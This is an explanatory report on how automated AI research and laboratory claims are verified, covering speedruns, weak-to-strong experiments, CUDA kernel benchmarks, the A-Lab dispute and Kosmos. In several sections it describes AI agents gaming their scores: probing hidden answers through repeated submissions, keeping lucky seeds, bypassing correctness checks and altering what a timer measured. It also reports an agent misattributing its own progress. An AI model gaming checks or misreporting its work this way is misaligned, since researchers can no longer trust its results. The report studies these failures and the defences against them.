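Here the score measures exactly what people wanted, but that isn't true of every problem, even in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited loopholes. For example, a problem may require a function that is never negative, but the evaluation code tests only a grid of points. A function that dips below zero between those points will pass.

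They also found that the score had to reward near misses, which is Wei's fifth condition. On a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of how many touched.

AlphaEvolve also did better when it was told what was possible. In one problem about finding small sets of points with a certain property, its sets were at first much larger than the best known. When the mathematicians told it how small a set could be, but not how to build one, its results improved immediately and eventually matched the known size. Mathematicians can't give this kind of hint for an open problem because they don't yet know what is possible.

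### Racing to train a small language model

The nanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 attempts by 18 AI models at a version of the contest scored by training steps. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps. The best human result was 2,600 steps, a claim still awaiting acceptance. Each agent had eight high-end GPUs and no internet access, and knew that a better method existed.

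A model that gets down to $s$ steps closes a share $(3290 - s)/690$ of the gap to the human record.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
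| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The individual records are reliable. To claim one, an agent had to train its recipe eight times, on random seeds it could not change. (A seed fixes the random choices in a training run.) The average loss had to be below 3.27859, slightly stricter than 3.28, which left about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Those odds imply that the loss varies by about 0.0013 from one seed to another. Prime Intellect tightened the rules because agents in earlier runs had passed the statistical test by abusing the number of samples.

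The ranking is less certain. For most models, Prime Intellect launched at least three runs and continued only the most promising one after a day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, while Fable 5 and Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart. Fable 5 built most of its final lead over the following week. Still, both models beat the others when compared at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text written.

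Almost all the models found the same good ideas, but they differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a bad result on one seed or blamed it for a crash that their own code had caused. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful change this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and went back to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that each made results worse alone, and found some pairs that helped.

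No run produced a fundamentally new method. Every winning ingredient resembled published work, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was due to the contest or a limit of the models. How much this matters is also hard to judge without assessing the novelty of the human records by the same standard. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. Agents were better at tuning than at inventing methods that worked across several settings, and human experts rarely found a new mechanism in the agents' submissions. Most of those agents used models older than Fable 5.

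### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a research problem from AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with judgements that are sometimes wrong. To study this with today's models, Wen and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters label which of two chat replies was better. A model with four billion parameters then learned from those labels. The aim was to make the larger model as accurate as it would have been with correct labels.

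The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

where $a$ is the trained model's accuracy, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the small model's, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the small model were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.5 would mean 70% accuracy.

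Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined work took 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The agents did better when each started from a different broad direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas. One of their methods kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the larger model's internal representation of the text. Another estimated how likely each label was to be wrong and corrected the doubtful ones.

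The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage, because the researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the nominal test set helped guide their search.

The agents also gamed the score, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. The correct answers were on a separate server, but an agent could change one prediction, resubmit and see whether the score rose. With only two possible labels, each comparison revealed one correct answer. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. Other agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next. On a similar task with maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the small model's labels.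 On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it was correct.

Limiting submissions helped only when the agents had around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, they rationed their submissions and used the same hacks again.

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on the maths and programming tasks, changing only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on programming, because it relied on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. They also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise, so its PGR of 0.78 in the original setting was a poor guide to this result. The test is weak evidence that the idea fails at scale, because they tried only one way of eliciting the model's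 own preferences and suspect that it worked badly.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

The follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), included more protection from the start. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

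Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. If the untrained model scored $b$ on a benchmark and the trained one scored $x$, the method closed a share $(x-b)/(1-b)$ of the distance to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 60%, 60% and 0% have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one benchmark per failure from the agents.

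The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Nearly all the gains also appeared in audits, in which one AI model invents new situations to provoke the bad behaviour and grades the response. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these failures each had up to eight hours to propose methods, and they contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence for the value of scoring many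 attempts automatically than for who has better ideas.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues compared ideas more fairly. The agents developed the researchers' ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs reached similar scores.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on the audits, while the released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the agent was optimising the audit score itself, so the audits were no longer an independent test.

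### Speed-ups that weren't real

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, the standard software for this work. A Twitter user found that some kernels exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let them avoid the correctness check (Import AI, 2025). Sakana admitted this within days, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

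Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how a kernel that does nothing, and so runs extremely fast, can pass. The evaluation code computes the right answer and leaves it in memory. If the kernel's output occupies the same memory, the code compares the right answer with itself.

Sakana's own follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found that many of the benchmark's tasks were flawed too. In some, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could swamp them, which makes wrong outputs hard to detect. The paper's new system averaged a speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks, but only 1.49 times without the flawed ones. A single fake speed-up of 120 times is enough to raise an average over 200 tasks by about 0.6.

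The problem extends beyond one company. On GSO, a benchmark for making software run faster, *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* found that 30% of models' solutions were hacks, and that 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests.

A measured improvement can include both real and fake gains, as it did in a 2026 speedrun on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The goal was to train a network to 94% accuracy on one GPU in less than the record time of 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. Fable 5's solution was scored as a 22% improvement, but after an audit removed the gaming and reran the solution 200 times, the real gain was 7.6%. That gain came mainly from training on shrunken images first, a trick familiar from other image contests that nobody had used in this one.

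Fable 5 had gained the rest by changing what the clock measured. It prepared the training data before the timer started, and it paused for 60 untimed seconds so that the chip could cool down and run faster. In other runs it resubmitted the same program to try to get a faster machine. It often used these tricks after it had reported its work finished and received an automatic message to keep improving.

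A search that keeps the highest-scoring result can be even more vulnerable to such flaws than training, because it needs to find an exploit only once, while training has to reward the exploit repeatedly to reinforce it.

### Hidden tests, fresh seeds and new data

Patching a measure fixes known flaws, but agents can still find new ones. The CIFAR auditors now count every solution's preparation time, and Lange and colleagues test kernels on several inputs instead of one. After Wen and colleagues patched their environment, the agents found new hacks.

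Hidden tests stop an agent from memorising the answers, but every reported score reveals a little about those answers, as the label-guessing trick shows. Rounding the scores would make it harder for an agent to see the effect of changing one prediction, though the agent could change several at a time. Hidden tests also fail if the same shortcut works on both them and the visible tests. In the weak-to-strong experiments, Wen and colleagues used a second test set of harder maths and programming questions, and methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on that too.

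Rerunning an experiment with fresh random seeds helps expose lucky scores. Suppose an agent tries 150 methods, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and scores each on its own random sample of 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of the 150 will on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high, so the best-scoring method will look about 9 points better than it is. On new questions its score would fall back to about 50%, whereas a new training seed on the same questions would remove only the luck that came from training. Neither rerun would have caught the kernel that did nothing, since it passes the test every time.

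Even a strict statistical threshold weakens if an agent can keep trying. If a recipe with no real advantage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on each attempt, it has about a 10% chance of passing at least once in 100 independent attempts. Most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught relied on repeated attempts. Their monitor, a model that read the agents' work afterwards, flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of these reran the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

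Checks on new data and under new conditions catch more problems. When Lange and colleagues ran their kernels on input sizes not used in the optimisation, the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while those for a more complex network kept theirs. The results of such checks depend on which new conditions researchers think to try.

A side check can also be too insensitive to catch substantial damage. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its damage to general abilities was statistically clear, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points because each test had only 200 or 300 questions. The winning methods for all ten failures passed, even though they all made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. A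 larger test would have detected smaller drops, but the agents' search depended on scoring each method within minutes.

### A gain without an explanation

If the measurement is sound, a higher score shows that one program or recipe beat another on that measure under those conditions, but not why it did better or whether it would do so elsewhere.

In mathematics, a proof can sometimes answer both questions. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points containing a line in every direction, on grids whose side is a prime number. The score came from many large primes, so a good score was evidence of a general pattern but could not prove that it held for every prime. In three dimensions, a second AI system derived a proof and a formula for the size of the sets, and a third formalized the proof in Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic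 curves and was too hard for the third system to formalize, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

Proofs like that are rare in machine learning. Researchers instead remove one part of a recipe at a time and rerun the rest, which shows only whether that part matters in combination with the others. In the nanoGPT speedrun, Kimi K3 set a record with the help of two mechanisms and later deleted both, because a new change had made them useless. An explanation of the first record based on those mechanisms would have been correct, but it would not have applied to the later recipe.

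An agent's own explanation of its progress is not reliable. In one CIFAR run, Fable 5 credited its progress to several design features that were already in the starting program.

A plausible theory can also fail. One step of the nanoGPT recipe approximates a calculation, and Kimi K3 suspected that a more accurate approximation would help. In a simulation, the change cut the worst error from about 32% to under 2%, even at the low numerical precision used in training. But in training, the loss rose from 3.2868 to 3.2890, a difference small enough that chance may have contributed. The result was enough to justify dropping the change, but it didn't explain why a more accurate calculation had failed to help.

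## Claims from automated laboratories and AI data analysis

Anyone with the right chips can rerun a training recipe and measure the loss, but a chemist who heats a mixture of powders still has to work out what the resulting powder is. The best-documented dispute over identifying such a product concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

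### How the A-Lab decided that it had succeeded

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of crystals with computed properties. The team took entries that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable and that were missing from the main catalogue of known crystal structures. They excluded materials that contained radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, would react with air, or had compositions already in a collection of recipes mined from about 24,000 papers. That left 146 candidates, and they picked those whose ingredients they could easily get.

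For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at angles that depend on how their atoms are spaced, so each crystalline substance produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. A mixture produces the overlapping patterns of all the crystalline substances in it.

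Two programs then interpreted the pattern. The first, a neural network, estimated which substances were present. Because the lab had no measured pattern for the target, the network was trained to recognise it from patterns simulated from the predicted structure. The second program ran a Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern the proposed mixture should produce and adjusts the proportions, atomic spacings and other parameters until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the product, the lab recorded a success and stopped working on that target. Otherwise an algorithm suggested another recipe.

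The experiment was real, but all it supplied was a curve. The verdict came from the two programs.

### What the critics found

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised concerns on Twitter, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton offered to work with him on a fuller analysis (Chemistry World, 2024). Their group's paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Of the 36 compounds the group counted as claimed full successes, 35 had at least one of four errors.

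| Alleged error | Compounds (of 36) |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted, although a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| A fit too poor to show what the sample contains | 18 |
| A fit to a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A correctly identified compound that was already in the catalogue | 3 |

The most common error comes from how the database represents crystals. Its calculations assign each type of atom its own positions, but in many real crystals two metals are scattered at random over the same positions. If a target differs from a known disordered compound only in its ordering, a claim to have made something new needs evidence of that ordering.

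Take Mg₃NiO₄, which the team obtained after regrinding and reheating a failed sample by hand. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel alternate in a regular way, which would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak. Without the ordering, the material is a blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which mix in any proportion and which chemists have studied for years. The size of the repeating unit in such a blend varies almost linearly between those of the two pure oxides, 4.214 and 4.1718 ångströms. The sample's was 4.2031, which gives a nickel share of

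$$\frac{4.214 - 4.2031}{4.214 - 4.1718} \approx 0.26$$

Mg₃NiO₄ should have a quarter. So the sample had very nearly the intended composition, and it was still a known material.

The X-ray pattern could distinguish the two versions of this compound if somebody looked for the missing peak, but it could barely do so for a compound of lead, tin and antimony. An atom's number of electrons determines how strongly it scatters X-rays, and tin and antimony have almost the same number, so the ordered and disordered versions have nearly identical patterns. Another kind of measurement might have settled which version it was, but better software would not have. Leeman and colleagues think the A-Lab made the disordered version, which chemists had already reported in the 1980s.

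Other cases were more obvious mistakes. For example, the fit for KMn₃O₆ missed some of the largest peaks in the data, while a known potassium manganese oxide would account for the main peaks.

The critics' general complaint is that the lab looked only for signs of its target. Because so many materials are known, a chemist also has to check whether some mixture of them, or of unreacted ingredients, would explain the pattern equally well. A weakness of the critics' own fits is that they rely on measurements reconstructed from published graphs, and the critics don't claim that their alternatives are definitive.

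### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That aim is reasonable for a paper about laboratory automation, but it does little to support a claim about 41 novel compounds.

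In their *Author Correction* (2026), published in January, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and refitted the patterns of the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, and reviewers checked this new analysis. The corrected paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reports 36 successes from 57 targets and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of them.

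It also counts a synthesis as successful if the product was either the ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Mg₃NiO₄ is a success under that rule, but not a discovery under the critics' rule. The lab's precision is therefore 90% (36 of 40) for making roughly what it set out to make, but zero for making anything new, if the critics are right.

Some disagreement about identification probably remains. Leeman and colleagues called half of the original fits too poor to rely on, while the team's re-analysis leaves only four compounds in doubt. Both counts can be right, because a bad automated fit doesn't prove that the target is absent.

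### Reporting every explanation that fits

Members of the same team later built a program that addresses the critics' complaint. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes how it searches through combinations of known substances, refines the promising ones and reports every combination that fits the data well. When the program cannot choose between them, a chemist can decide, or another instrument can measure which elements are in each part of the sample.

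They first tested *Dara* on 20 powder mixtures they had blended themselves, so they knew what each contained. On two-minute scans, *Dara* identified all the ingredients and nothing else in 18 mixtures, compared with 16 for Jade, a widely used commercial program. On eight-minute scans, it did so for all 20, compared with 18 for Jade.

The second test used 20 products of real reactions in the A-Lab, for which nobody knew the right answers. Fei and colleagues could therefore only count how often each method accounted for every peak. A human expert did so 16 times, *Dara* 15 times and Jade 7 times. The expert had seen *Dara*'s suggestions, so the close agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. The count also doesn't resolve the original problem, that a set of substances can account for every peak and still be the wrong set.

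### Kosmos and the fifth of its statements that were wrong

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a goal from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. It runs no physical experiments. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that each cycle launches up to ten tasks, with some agents writing code to analyse the data and others searching the literature. The system saves summaries of the results in a shared store, which it uses to choose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and produces three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

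To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists didn't get Kosmos's code or citations, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
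| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements, which interpret the data in light of the literature, are what most scientists would want from such a system, but little more than half of them were right. Because there were only 19, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The literature figure may also overstate accuracy, because a statement passed if a published source supported it, and published findings can be wrong.

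In one of the successful runs, Kosmos's interpretation went further than its data. Kosmos received measurements of chemicals in the brains of 17 mice, some of which researchers had cooled into a protective, torpor-like state. It reached the researchers' main conclusion, then unpublished, that cooling mostly affects the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also tried to show that the brain was recycling old nucleotides rather than making new ones. But telling recycling from new production requires measuring how fast chemicals turn into one another, and the dataset recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the conclusion therefore can't be definitive, a problem that rerunning the code would not have revealed.

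Citations make each statement easier to trace, but they don't show which fifth of the statements is wrong. If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with an independent 79.4% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 32%.

Seven academic groups that worked with the company estimated that a full run did as much research as they would do in about six months. A separate tally gives 4.1 months, assuming 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. Both figures estimate how long people would have taken to do the work, without subtracting the time needed to check it.

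Edison Scientific has since rebuilt Kosmos around a single code-writing agent that discusses its approach with the user and responds to feedback, so the accuracy figures describe an older design. According to its news page, the company has also raised $70 million and, in May 2026, announced a partnership with the drug maker Incyte, but neither development shows whether the synthesis statements have improved.

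### Deciding what to test

The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day, and only 30% of its recipes produced their target. Google DeepMind's GNoME project has predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. At the A-Lab's pace, even one attempt at each would take about 290 years.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect this imbalance to get worse, because the cost of generating another hypothesis is approaching zero but the cost of a physical test is not. Some tests do get cheaper, and sequencing a human genome now costs a tiny fraction of what it once did. But the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each approved drug has doubled roughly every nine years, to an estimated $2.6 billion. Clinical trials also need volunteers, who could become scarcer if AI proposes treatments for ever narrower groups of patients.

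When a laboratory can test only a few of its hypotheses, what it finds depends heavily on how it chooses them. A verifier too unreliable to give the final verdict can therefore be very valuable as an inexpensive filter before testing. Suppose again that 1% of 10,000 hypotheses are true, and that a laboratory can test 100 of them. If it chooses them at random, it will find about one true hypothesis. If it tests only hypotheses that have passed the earlier verifier with 15% precision, it will find about 15, and at 48% precision it will find about 48.

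A laboratory with a fixed budget should favour tests with a high $pV/c$, where $c$ is the cost of the test, $p$ is the probability that it confirms a result, and $V$ is the value of that result. A $10,000 test with a 10% chance of success yields ten discoveries per million dollars. A $1,000 test with a 2% chance yields 20, so it is the better choice if the discoveries are equally valuable.

Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to make this kind of comparison and revise it as results arrive. They propose an economy in which people and agents negotiate over laboratory time, money and data, with prices for contributions and rules for assigning credit. Simulations would filter hypotheses before the expensive tests but would not replace those tests. Negative results would also have a price, and there is some evidence that such results are valuable. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment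 in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. The A-Lab also reused its failures. It recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances, which let it skip recipes that would lead to the same intermediate products and cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%.

The economy has been proposed but not yet tested. Its hardest input to estimate is probably $V$, since Tomašev and colleagues concede that a result's impact can't always be estimated in advance. The economy would also need reliable verdicts before it paid anyone. A market that rewarded laboratories for each new compound could have paid the A-Lab for 41 compounds in 2023, two years before the correction.

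### Laboratories as a source of reward

A laboratory could also supply the score in reinforcement learning. The A-Lab used its results to choose which recipe to try next, but not to retrain its recipe models. Choosing recipes this way improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had previously had a yield of zero. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes newer systems of this general kind, in which an AI system generates a hypothesis, an automated laboratory tests it, and the result informs the next hypothesis. The British funding agency ARIA has been experimenting with these systems.

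Training AI models on laboratory results is still mostly a plan. Periodic Labs, co-founded in 2025 by A-Lab co-author Ekin Dogus Cubuk, plans to build automated laboratories and train its models on the results of their experiments. Such an announcement is evidence that investors are interested, but it doesn't show that the training works.

The number of experiments needed for training is an obstacle. *Tülu 3* used about 30,000 training questions, and DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. If each attempt needed its own experiment, one pass through 30,000 questions with 16 attempts each would require 480,000 experiments, which would take the A-Lab 63 years. More furnaces would help, as would methods that learn more from each result. Training on simulators, as Bisht and colleagues recommend, would avoid the wait, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents are good at finding flaws in simulators.

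The other obstacle is that the verdicts can be wrong. A model trained to propose targets for the A-Lab, and rewarded whenever the 2023 software reported a new compound, would learn to propose ordered versions of known disordered materials. The disordered material forms readily, its X-ray pattern resembles the target's, and the target isn't in the catalogue, so the software would report a new compound. The model's reward would keep rising even though it was only rediscovering known materials.

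A small part of the A-Lab, the program that refined the fits, did learn by reinforcement. Its objective was to reduce the difference between the calculated and measured patterns. That difference is a fast, continuous score of the kind Wei's law favours, but a structure can fit the measured pattern well and still be wrong.

### Making hidden assumptions explicit

A Lean proof has to state everything it relies on. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, propose using this requirement outside mathematics. An AI agent receives a scientific question, builds a mathematical model and lists the assumptions it has added. It then writes a Lean proof that its answer follows from the assumptions and the data. Once Lean accepts the proof, a researcher reads only the assumptions and the conclusion, and approves them or sends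 them back.

In their simplest example, somebody has drawn ten balls without replacement from a box of 50 black and white balls, and all ten were black. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The problem is to find the probability that the next ball is black.

The question has no single answer until someone decides how the boxes vary. Both of the agents tested, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed a beta-binomial distribution, a standard choice for counts of this kind. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which act like black and white balls already seen. The average requires $a/(a+b) = 0.75$. Writing $s$ for $a+b$, the standard deviation requires

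$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{50}\cdot\frac{s+50}{s+1} = 0.1^2$$

which gives $s = 28.4$, so $a = 21.3$ and $b = 7.1$. Ten black draws add ten to $a$, and the probability that the next ball is black is

$$\frac{21.3 + 10}{28.4 + 10} = \frac{313}{384} \approx 81.5\%$$

Lean checked the algebra, but the researcher had to approve the beta-binomial distribution and the rule for drawing balls. Suppose an agent had taken 0.1 to be the spread in the underlying rate at which a factory fills boxes with black balls, not the spread in the boxes. Then $s$ would be 17.75 and the answer would be 84%. Lean would also accept that proof, so only the researcher could notice that it answers a different question.

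For the box, the researcher read 23 lines of one agent's 363-line proof and 24 of the other's 289. Over all four test questions, the most anyone had to read was 97 lines. These counts probably overstate how much work is saved, since judging whether an assumption is realistic can take far longer than following a line of algebra, and the researcher has to be able to read Lean.

The answers to two of the other questions depended heavily on the assumptions. One agent estimated that a cup of coffee takes about 22 minutes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C, and the other estimated 30 to 32. They had chosen different cups, and the first had assumed that the cup stores no heat. For the number of fish in a simulated lake, one agent's main scenario gave an average of about 5,870 and the other gave about 3,388, with a range of 2,554 to 4,399. The researcher had approved both sets of assumptions and Lean had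 accepted both proofs, but the two estimates can't both be close to the true number. The agent with the higher estimate also showed that its figure rose to about 17,000 when it assumed that fish were harder to detect.

The method also can't detect a bad measurement, which enters the proof as another assumption, and it can't prove a general theory from observations. Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge that data support a theory only given further assumptions, such as a probability model. In the A-Lab's case, a formal analysis would have had to state that the metals in Mg₃NiO₄ were ordered. A solid-state chemist would probably have rejected that assumption, but a reviewer who didn't know about disorder might have approved it.

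Most scientific arguments are too long and loose to put into Lean. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, suggests a less strict format, a "blueprint" that accompanies a paper and diagrams how its claims, evidence and assumptions are linked. A blueprint doesn't prove the claims, but it lets a reader examine one link without reconstructing the whole argument. Ma favors it partly because it saves effort, since the author lays out the argument once and readers who want to check it don't each have to work it out from the prose. However, a careless author, or a model writing for one, can still draw a tidy diagram of a bad argument, and making the blueprint is extra work for the author.

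## Open-ended AI research questions with no fixed measure

A paper can be sound at every step of its argument and still not be worth publishing. It may answer an easier question than the one it started with, or repeat something specialists already know. Open-ended research has no measure, fixed in advance, of how well a question has been answered, so an agent can't just try things until a score improves. Agents do well when they have such a score. Chen and colleagues found that agents with benchmarks to optimise beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

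### Two papers that were not yet public

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a fixed measure, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good unreleased paper, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review is unreliable, and a developer can submit many papers and mention only the acceptances.

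Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In one, a team led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute studied whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that people can measure and adjust separately by changing the model's weights. The other, from a group at the University of Toronto, is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. Its accuracy drops without warning when new data differ from the examples it works from. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this type of model.

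The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for its own model calls, a separate budget for GPUs, and access to the web. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a second copy of the model, which saw only the finished PDF and a review form. People stepped in three times, to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

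The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Alarm for TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Engineering did not hold the agents back. They debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but this didn't happen. The literature reviews impressed both graders, who said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ones.

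The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent tried don't work, so the experimental results were probably right, but the agent's conclusion from them was far too broad. The agent fell back on an alarm that used only the model's outputs and was very close to published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real shifts.

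The other agent chose five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), trained models on text showing each one, and measured the result mainly by counting words typical of the trait. David Africa, the grader, pointed out that this may be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not anything deeper about it has changed. He was interested in the agent's finding that training a model on the style of a misbehaving AI did not make it misbehave more widely. Researchers in the area would expect it to, but he suspected that the agent's small training sets partly explained the result.

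### What went wrong over six days

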